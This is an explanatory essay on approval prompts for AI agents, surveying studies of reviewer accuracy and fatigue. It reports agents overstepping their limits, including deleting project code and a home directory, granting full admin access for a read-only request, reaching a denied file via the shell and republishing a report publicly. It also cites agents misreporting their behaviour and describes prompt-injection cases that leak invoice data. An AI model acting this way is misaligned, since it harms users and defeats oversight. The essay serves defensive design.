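# Asking people to approve AI agent actions they cannot evaluate

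## What an approval prompt asks of a person

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it edit files, run commands, search mailboxes, send messages and make payments. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agent products stop at certain points and show an approval prompt, a message that describes what the agent is about to do, with a choice to allow or refuse it. The person who answers the prompt is the reviewer, usually the person who gave the agent its task.

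Approval prompts are common. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The design depends on the reviewer being able to tell a good action from a bad one using what is on the screen. For many actions, the reviewer can. Anyone can give a sensible answer to "delete the folder old-drafts?" if the folder is their own. But agents also ask about commands whose effect depends on a script that the prompt leaves out, strings no person can read, and code changes thousands of lines long, and approval may mean very little in these cases.

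### One tool call, from proposal to execution

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads the request and carries it out.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reproduce a small case from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wanted the word "hello" changed to "replaced" in a file called foo, which sat one directory above the project. The sequence runs like this:

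1. The model writes a tool call. The operation is "run a shell command" and the argument is a short script that checks whether foo exists, substitutes the word, and then searches the file for both words to confirm the change.
2. The harness compares the call with the limits in force. Codex has two layers of these, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* keeps apart. A sandbox technically limits which files, networks and systems the agent's commands can reach. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Under the standard settings Codex works freely inside the project directory but needs permission to edit files elsewhere or to use the network, and foo is elsewhere.
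3. The harness shows the approval prompt, which contains the script. One of the answers on offer is yes, and don't ask again for `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place.
4. The user allows the action, the harness runs the script, and "hello" in foo becomes "replaced".
5. The harness hands the output back to the model, which writes its next tool call.

A session can go round this loop hundreds of times.

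The command in the example changed one word in one file, but to learn that from the prompt, the user had to read a short, dense program containing a conditional, an error message and two utilities. A user fluent in shell scripting can do this in perhaps half a minute, while other users will guess. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production systems also show a raw command on a single line, and a few products show little more than "Allow this action?"

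A sandbox, unlike an approval prompt, works whether or not anybody is paying attention, but it is imprecise. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked legitimate test runs and builds. The harness then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, which meant another prompt. A sandboxed agent can also still delete the project.

In public reports, when an agent proposes something harmful, it is mostly by mistake. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and listed a wrong action by the model as a cause in 130 of them. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as the name of that directory. In 21 reports the cause was prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or message makes an agent follow someone else's instructions.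 That figure is probably low, because victims are less likely to notice a stolen password than a wiped drive, and so less likely to report it.

### When an approval carries information

An approval is evidence about an action only if the same reviewer would probably have refused a harmful one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that anyone overseeing an automated system needs for this: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to reduce risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar list and describes approval without such conditions as largely a formality. For an approval prompt, these requirements amount to five conditions, all of which must hold at once.

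The reviewer has to see the action that the harness will actually execute, including the tool, arguments and destination. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their behaviour (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). The action also has to stay the same after approval. The term "approval laundering" describes cases where the executed action differs from the approved one.

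A person can see an action without understanding its effect. For example, an approval prompt can accurately show the full command `python3 setup.py`, but approving it authorises whatever code setup.py contains.

The reviewer also needs to know what the user authorised, which may not be on the screen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Some steps later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The action looks fine alone but is a cumulative violation, because the earlier steps make it break the user's instructions.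 To catch it, the reviewer needs the original restriction, the exact action, and the chain of steps that connects them. Hossain and colleagues judge that conventional prompts show only part of the action, and neither the restriction nor the chain of steps. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, similarly describe how programmers must judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated.

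Whether a reviewer has enough time for a prompt depends as much on the other prompts as on that one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that the user is trying to finish a task while guarding against the agent doing it. These aims conflict at every prompt, because reviewing the action interrupts the task.

Last, refusing an action has to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to change something, such as a stop button that malfunctions. Agent products have a similar problem. In several of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the harness denied a read through its built-in file tool, but the agent could open the same file with the shell command `cat`. A reviewer who refuses a read in such a system blocks one way of opening the file, and may well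 believe they have protected it.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call, ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, and keep a human in the loop who can deny a call. These recommendations cover whether the person can see and refuse a call, but leave it to the application's developers to ensure that the person understands the call, is authorised to approve it, and has time to decide.

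### Not looking, and not being able to judge

When a reviewer approves a harmful action, the cause is often approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar prompts. That is the usual diagnosis, but a reviewer who is paying full attention can also have no basis for judging the action. A designer who mistakes one problem for the other will fix the wrong thing.

Suppose an agent proposes `rm -rf ~/Documents`, which deletes the user's documents folder, in the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. Any programmer can read that command, so a reviewer who allows it wasn't looking. This happens often. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught a clearly dangerous command. The remedy is to show fewer prompts, so that people read the ones that remain.

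Suppose the agent proposes `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a program written in the language Rust. It is the first prompt of the day, and the reviewer is fresh and careful. One of the libraries the project depends on is malicious, and its build script will read the reviewer's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. The reviewer can't detect this by studying the prompt, because the same command starts a harmless build. A different display would help. For instance, the experimental filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues handles this case with a question that names the key file when the script tries to read it. A rule that no command may read that file would also protect the key, even if the reviewer approves the build.

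Reducing the number of prompts and showing more detail in each one solve different problems. Someone who sees fewer prompts still can't tell from `cargo build` what the command will do. More detail doesn't help with `rm -rf ~/Documents`, which is already clear. Worse, telling people to concentrate on prompts they can't judge uses up attention they need for the ones they can.

Both problems occur in practice. Among the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues labelled 80 "auto-approved", where users had turned the prompts off or let everything through, and 31 "uninformative approval", where the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. These counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is in ordinary use. The reports are GitHub issues, posts and vulnerability records, and only 158 describe confirmed harm, while the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.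 The counts probably also understate how closely the two problems are linked. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to always allow actions, which is plausible because people who find that reading the prompts never changes their answer will stop reading them.

This is also why approval logs are hard to interpret. A quick yes might come from a tired reviewer, a baffled one, or an expert who recognised the command at a glance. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A better way to separate these cases is to imagine a competent, fully attentive person looking at the same screen for a realistic amount of time. If that person would get the answer right, the action is checkable, and a wrong answer points to inattention. Otherwise, the action is uncheckable as shown, however conscientious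 the actual reviewer is. Some readers could check the Codex script from earlier and others could not, so applying the test requires specifying a reviewer and a time limit.

Paying attention to a prompt and understanding it were separate problems before AI agents, though the early figures are now dated. In 2012 Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* that 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when installing a phone app, and that only 3% of survey respondents could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. A year later, in *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt examined records of more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about connection security, compared with 33% of Firefox's equivalent. Even then, the design of a warning seemed to matter a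 great deal.

### Two error rates

A designer needs two numbers to find out whether an approval step works. The unsafe approval rate, which should be low, is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that the reviewer approves. The legitimate approval rate, which should be high, is the share of harmless, authorised proposals that the reviewer approves.

It is tempting to track only the unsafe rate, since that is where the disasters are. Take twenty proposals, four harmful and sixteen harmless, and four imaginary reviewers:

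| Reviewer | Harmful approved | Unsafe approval rate | Harmless approved | Legitimate approval rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0 of 16 | 0% | 4 of 20 |
| Approves everything | 4 of 4 | 100% | 16 of 16 | 100% | 16 of 20 |
| Flips a coin | 2 of 4 | 50% | 8 of 16 | 50% | 10 of 20 |
| Reads and judges | 1 of 4 | 25% | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 17 of 20 |

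A reviewer who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but makes the agent useless. Counting correct answers is also a poor measure. Approving everything scores 16 out of 20, only slightly below the reviewer who reads the proposals, and would score 99% if only one proposal in a hundred were harmful. The first three reviewers approve harmful and harmless proposals at the same rate, so their answers carry no information about the action.

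In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, twenty volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 harmful proposals (55%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (91.7%). They approved harmless proposals about 1.7 times as often as harmful ones, which is better than chance, but not by as much as most people would want from a safeguard. Half of the proposals in the study were harmful, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see, and people who rarely see a harmful action may well do worse.

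A low approval rate for legitimate actions also reduces safety, because people get around controls that stop them working. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, switched off its delete protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

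## How to tell whether an action can be checked

One way to find out whether an action can be checked is to imagine a harmful action that even an attentive, competent reviewer could not tell apart from the harmless one. If such an action exists, closer reading won't help, and the designer has to find out where the two actions differ.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks a coding agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. Separate models reviewed the agent's actions and allowed or blocked them. One of these models, reading the full conversation and the command, blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. After it received a report of what each command had done in a trial run, it blocked 1.0% of the safe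 twins and 84.3% of the harmful commands. The experiment didn't include people, but a person who sees only the command also lacks the information in that report, and telling that person to be stricter would mostly lead them to refuse more harmless work.

### Four questions, in order

The twins can differ in four places, so there are four questions to ask. If the answer to any of them is "no", the reviewer cannot check the action as it stands.

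1. Is the content that decides the matter on the screen? If not, show it.
2. Can the reviewer read it in that form? If not, translate it.
3. Is everything else that the effect depends on there too, such as earlier steps, the state of the system and the destination? If not, add the context.
4. Can the reviewer get through it in the time they have? If not, shrink it.

The order of the questions matters because fixing one problem can cause the next. A hidden argument may turn out to be an encoded string when it is shown, and both decoding it and adding context give the reviewer more to read. The designer should therefore return to the first question after each fix. If an action still fails after every fix, a person's approval can't protect anyone from it, and it needs a technical limit or a rule instead.

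The first question is easiest to answer for file edits, because the tool call contains the change itself. Shell commands such as `cargo build` are harder, because the call doesn't include the code they start. Where people look also matters. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they skim permission requests, 31.8% that they check the named file, and 25.2% that they focus on the command or title. Many reviewers will therefore miss an argument at the far end of a long line, even though it is on the screen.

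An action fails the second question when its content appears in a form meant for machines. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users, three quarters of whom had used a wallet for more than a year. Most checked the amount and the recipient, but the users rated function names the hardest part of a request to understand, even though the function determines what the transaction does. Everyday tools have the same problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without software backgrounds and calls their difficulty "semantic, not numerical" because they have to recognize spending, publishing or deletion from technical tool names that don't describe those consequences.

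People seem to object more often when they can understand what they are being asked to approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is only suggestive, because users may reject a clear and harmless plan when they prefer a different approach.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local from cumulative violations, which matters for the third question. A local violation is evident from the call and its arguments. If the agent tries to make a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out, for example, highlighting the recipient is enough to expose the violation. Highlighting doesn't help expose a cumulative violation, such as sending the raw invoice rows to the auditor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the state an agent depends on may be hidden,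 delayed or stale when it acts, so the system should look up such facts just before the action. For facts the system can't establish, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built has a separate "unknown" verdict, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign of safety.

Time comes last because the other three remedies all take time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a short description of the action took a median of 16 seconds to decide and scored 57% on comprehension questions. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's restriction and a log of every earlier step took 39 seconds and scored 77%. A fourth version organised the same facts around the action's consequence. Volunteers who saw it took 33 seconds and scored 82%, although with 20 people per version the improvement over 77% may be chance. A prompt can therefore be shortened without leaving facts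 out.

In practice, reviewers may give a prompt much less time than that. Yan's participants who had to approve or deny every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 30 words of plain English.

### Ten actions

The table assumes that the approver is a programmer who gave the agent its task, and that the approval prompt shows the raw tool call. It lists only the first question each action fails. Many actions would fail another question even after that problem was fixed.

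| Action | First "no" | What the reviewer can't tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command containing an access key, which the prompt masks | 1. Shown | Which key it is and what it opens | Show the key's name, type and reach, but never its value |
| Pass on a base64 string (data rewritten as letters, digits and a few symbols) | 2. Readable | What the string contains | Decode it, then start again at question 1 |
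| Start a container image (a packaged program) named by its hash | 2. Readable | Which program it is and who published it | Put the name, version and publisher beside the hash |
| Install a new package | 1. Shown | What code runs during installation | Show the install scripts, or stop them running |
| Accept a 3,000-line diff | 4. Time | Whether a few bad lines sit among the good ones | Split the change into parts a person can review |
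| Make a token transfer call | 2. Readable | What moves, how much and to whom | Decode the call into asset, amount and recipient |
| Delete everything that matches a filter | 3. Context | How many items match, and which | Run the filter first and show the count and some examples |
| Run a database migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) | 1. Shown | Which tables the script alters or drops | Show the statements and the rows they affect |
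| Grant a cloud role | 2. Readable | What the role permits | List its powers beside the original request |
| Send a file assembled earlier | 3. Context | Where the contents came from | Show their origin and the user's restriction |

The hash in the container row is unreadable, but it is more precise than a version label. According to Docker's documentation, a hash identifies one exact image, whereas a publisher can later attach the same label to different contents. Replacing the hash with a name would make the prompt easier to read but make it less certain which image the action would use, so the reviewer needs both.

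Installing a JavaScript package with npm, the standard installer, has fewer hidden effects than it did before July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12 no longer runs a package's install scripts unless someone explicitly allows them. The package's own code still runs once the program uses it.

An action that uses a filter to select its targets is harder to check than it looks. A reviewer can understand "Delete log files older than 30 days" but can't tell whether it matches twelve files or twelve thousand, or whether the logs include the only copy of an audit record. Scope errors are common when agents do damage. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which the model had understood the task but extended it too far, including one where the user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created and the agent deleted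 all the project's code. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs), a number that would have been enough to make most reviewers stop.

The size of an effect can also reveal a bad migration. In one test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, and the agent proposed that same command, which also dropped three tables. The report from the trial run showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. That is reason enough to refuse the command until someone has explained the shrinkage.

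The 3,000-line diff would take too long to check. Reading it at one line per second would take 50 minutes, and nobody understands unfamiliar code that quickly. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code those agents produce (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

### A short command that runs an unread script

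In another of the tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a project script called `check-deps.py` read .env, a file in which projects commonly keep passwords and keys, and tried to send the contents out. If a programmer asks an agent to check whether the project's dependencies are in order, the agent may find this script and propose `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. The command is short, the file name fits the task, and a reviewer who checks the named file will be satisfied.

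The command fails the first question because the prompt names the script but doesn't show its contents. If the script has twenty plain lines, displaying it lets a programmer read them and decide. But the script may call a second script, which calls a third, and the reviewer soon runs out of time. It may also start a compiled program, which a person can't read. The dangerous tasks in the experiment hid their harm in several such ways, including chains of scripts and compiled programs.

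Even readable code can leave a reviewer unsure. Wu, Chen and colleagues had the automated reviewer's model predict each command's effects from the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks, the same share as without the predictions. It stopped blocking harmless commands only when shown their observed effects. The better remedy for an unread script may therefore be to run it in an isolated copy of the project and show what it did. The report for check-deps.py showed that the script had read .env, attempted outside connections and changed no files, which a person can judge in a few seconds.

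A trial run has weaknesses too, because the script may behave differently the next time or detect that it is in a test. The isolated copy also needs its network access switched off or faked, since nobody can undo a message that has left the machine.

Being familiar with a command is not enough to evaluate it. Many programmers have approved `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and compiles a project afresh, hundreds of times. But what it deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe one project where the command removes only the build directory and another where the same command removes the source code and the project's entire history. Whether the Makefile is called missing content or missing context, the reviewer needs to see its instructions or their effect.

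### A git push that may be a leak

The command `git push origin main`, which programmers run many times a day, uploads saved changes from the programmer's machine to a shared copy of the project. This is routine when the shared copy is the team's private repository, but the same command leaks confidential code if the repository is public.

The prompt gives the reviewer almost no help with this. "origin" is a nickname for an address stored in a settings file. Showing the address would help, but the reviewer still couldn't tell from it whether the repository is public, because that is a setting on the hosting service that the repository's owner can change. The prompt also doesn't show the changes to be uploaded, so the push fails the first question as well as the third. A prompt that a person could check might read: "Upload 3 changes (14 files) from the billing project to acme/website, which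 anyone on the internet can read."

Anthropic made a similar fix to its own automated reviewer, which now checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination before it runs. Knowing that the destination is public isn't enough, because people who maintain open-source software push to public repositories all day and would soon start ignoring a warning at every push. A mismatch between where the material belongs and where it is going is a better sign of a problem. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

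### The same action, two reviewers

Whether an action can be checked also depends on who is checking it. In the cloud role example from the table, a finance manager asks an agent to give a new accountant read-only access to the company's cloud bills, and the agent proposes a role with the policy `IAMFullAccess`. IAM is the service that controls who may do what in Amazon's cloud. A cloud engineer recognises at once that anyone with this policy can grant themselves every other permission in the account, so the role amounts to full control. The finance manager doesn't recognise the abbreviation and sees no obvious conflict with billing. The action therefore passes the second question only when the engineer reviews it. Anthropic reports a similar real case, in which an agent asked to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full administrative control.

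The engineer is not always the right person to answer such a prompt. An engineer who receives it in a shared queue, without the manager's request, knows what the role does but not what anyone wanted it for. The engineer can't tell whether the new colleague really is an administrator, which the manager could have settled immediately, and so fails the third question. One prompt can give both people the information they lack: "This role can change any permission in the account. The request was for read-only access to billing." The audit list in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar test of whether the approval for each high-consequence action lets a non-expert understand what authority they are lending.

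Reviewers are poor judges of whether they can evaluate an action. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of surveyed practitioners said they fully understood what their agents do, yet almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. A designer will learn more by showing people an approval prompt, asking what will happen if they allow it, and comparing their answers with what the action does. The test should use the people who will answer the prompt in practice and give them the same few seconds to do it.

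## How often people catch a harmful action at the prompt

The most direct evidence comes from a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the test and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

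The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%, so their unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. With this many people, chance could plausibly shift the result by about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was not hard to detect from the available information.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but fatigue during the session accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had stayed at 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and approved the other 874. Some testers may have brought habits from their own work with agents, which a count of prompts within one session doesn't measure. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start.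 Still, a designer who halves the number of prompts shouldn't expect users to catch most dangerous commands.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it.

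Suppose one proposal in a hundred is harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of proposals, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Someone who approves 97% might be refusing the harmful proposal and two harmless ones, or refusing three harmless ones and approving the harmful one, so the approval rate doesn't show whether they caught it. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise mean that users became more careless, that agents improved, or that the mix of users and prompts changed.

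Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to say no. But they may be rejecting harmless plans they dislike, which means the rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting harm.

The tester study is more informative because the right answer was known, but it gives only one of the two error rates a designer needs. Anthropic did not report how often the testers approved harmless proposals. If that rate was 97%, the same as users' approval rate in production, testers approved harmless proposals only 1.12 times as often as harmful ones, so their approval was weak evidence that a proposal was harmless. If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful before review, about 0.9 in 1,000 of the approved proposals would still be harmful.

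The number of people who turn prompts off is better evidence that people tire of them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Convenience could explain much of this, but whatever the reason, the 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still receive.

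### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were working in a temporary environment and not in their own code, so they had little reason to protect the files. A tester who recognised the danger might also reasonably have assumed that the command could do no harm there. This would make people look worse at catching harmful actions than they are. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. They didn't know that the evaluation concerned their answers to prompts, so they may have put the extra care into the coding.

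It also matters whether the testers could understand the command. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check how clear the danger was.

A low human score also supported a product decision by Anthropic, which published the result in the announcement that its automated reviewer would become the default. This is no reason to think the count is wrong, but it would be valuable for an outside team to repeat the test and publish the commands and both error rates. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which makes sense only if careful review is very different from what most of the testers were doing.

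Some evidence comes from people working on their own projects. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This figure can't be converted into a catch rate, because the sample includes only suspicious sessions and the grading didn't count harmful actions that users refused. It does show that people sometimes approve damaging actions even when they have something to lose.

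### When people expect a threat

Reviewers do much better when their only task is to look for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on the machine. The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86.4% of their clearly dangerous commands. The two studies used different commands and different people, but a gap that large suggests that many people fail to catch dangerous commands in ordinary work that they are able to recognise.

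Some players scored high by refusing many commands. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

In Yan's study, which used prompts in plain language, 34 people had to decide on all 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They refused those seven 59.7% of the time and approved the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, which many people would welcome, raises the refusal rate to about 68%.

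| Test | Reviewers | Harmful or unauthorised share of prompts | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing a coding task | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people without software backgrounds | 39% | 59.7% |
| Wauters | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% |

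In the last three tests, people's only task was to review prompts, and a third or more of the prompts should have been refused. Everyday work is much closer to the first row. A designer who tests a prompt by showing colleagues a dozen examples, half of them harmful, will probably overestimate how often people catch harmful actions in everyday use.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues covered 80 reviewers and 960 decisions in all. Its volunteers who saw the conventional prompt did worse than the other two groups of dedicated reviewers, and they also had the least information. The three tests differ too much for a reliable comparison, but the result is what one would expect if alertness can't make up for missing information.

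### When nobody could have caught it

The commands in Anthropic's test were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so the result mostly measures whether people were paying attention. We can still roughly estimate how people would do with uncheckable actions. If a harmful action looks exactly like a harmless one, a reviewer will refuse both equally often. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and nearly all permission prompts are presumably for harmless actions. Users would therefore stop about 3% of the harmful actions they couldn't tell apart from harmless ones, and only by chance. This is a prediction from the definition of an uncheckable action, not a measurement.

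The prediction would be too pessimistic if people became suspicious whenever they couldn't understand a prompt. They would then catch more harmful actions but also refuse more harmless ones. Some people do react this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests they didn't expect, and interviewees named unfamiliar commands as a reason for caution.

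Other people trust an agent more when its work is outside their expertise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found this among some of the 17 experienced developers they interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another said they usually have to trust the model when the code uses a library they don't know. Relying on reviewers to refuse whatever they don't understand is therefore a large risk.

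### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

An approval prompt at least tells the reviewer that there is something to decide. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice that an agent is working against them when there is no such prompt. They recruited 303 people to use HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace they had built. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Everyone got one of three risk warnings, which ranged from a single notice at the start to an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

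After finishing all their tasks, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. In the group with the weakest warning, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% also described correctly what had gone wrong. The first measure is generous because it includes people who were unsure, while the second is strict because a person can sensibly refuse a suspicious action without being able to explain the attack. Neither measures how often people catch a harmful action at an approval prompt, because participants were reporting from memory and had not been asked to allow or refuse a particular action.

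The 8.6% also seems to be a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. They report an overall rate of 14.1% across the three warnings, but they also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack. Both numbers can be right if the rates are shares of tasks and the 85 people noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The paper also gives two sizes for the weakest-warning group, 101 and 183 people, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Detection was still poor, reaching only 25% even with the interrupting alert.

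Technical experts did no better. With the weakest warning, they noticed something 6.8% of the time, against 9.6% for everyone else. The figures were 0.0% for experts and 8.1% for others when the agent recommended a software package, and 9.1% and 13.5% when the task was to judge a candidate's code. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and take for granted how the agent produced it. That is plausible, but each single-task figure for experts is based on a few dozen people at most, so a handful of people account for the gaps. It is safer to conclude that expertise didn't visibly help than that it made people less likely to notice.

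Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks about as often as the rest (8.0% and 8.9%). In the group shown the weakest warning, only 24% noticed it. One IT professional said they had seen no alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".

### How developers say they decide

Developers describe similar behavior in their own work. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver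 something, described deciding to test that it worked and ship it without reading any of it.

The decline in care may be larger than people report. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a small study of everyday AI use in which people's oversight often lapsed without their noticing. It then examines the same problem among programmers whose agents sometimes returned code with hidden flaws.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving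 without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types of action. This doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it suggests that telling developers about agent disasters would do little to make them review actions more closely.

Developers who review code carefully are not necessarily careful at the prompt. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, the lists of lines that a code change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues point out that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

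Nobody can study every prompt, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of developers said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This works only if the reviewer can recognize those requests at a glance. `rm -rf ~/Documents` is visibly a deletion, but `python3 setup.py` looks routine even if the script deletes the same folder, so it will probably get only a quick look.

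Developers also focus on the parts of the work that they can read. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, spent a lot of time agreeing a plan with the agent, then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent did. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. This was less risky than it sounds because they mostly delegated small tasks. The habit may help explain why users reject so many plans and so few individual actions. It fails when an agent departs from its plan, because the developer is no longer examining the steps where that happens.

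Checking the steps afterwards isn't a dependable substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes experiments in which people with a detailed log of a computer-operating agent's steps still missed small errors with large consequences.

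## Secrets, hashes and encoded values

An agent that calls an online service usually has to send a credential, such as a password or an API key (a long random string that a program uses to log in). An approval prompt that shows the key exposes it to anyone who can see the screen, or a screenshot or log of the session. If the prompt shows asterisks instead, the reviewer can't tell the key for a test account from the key for the company's live payment system.

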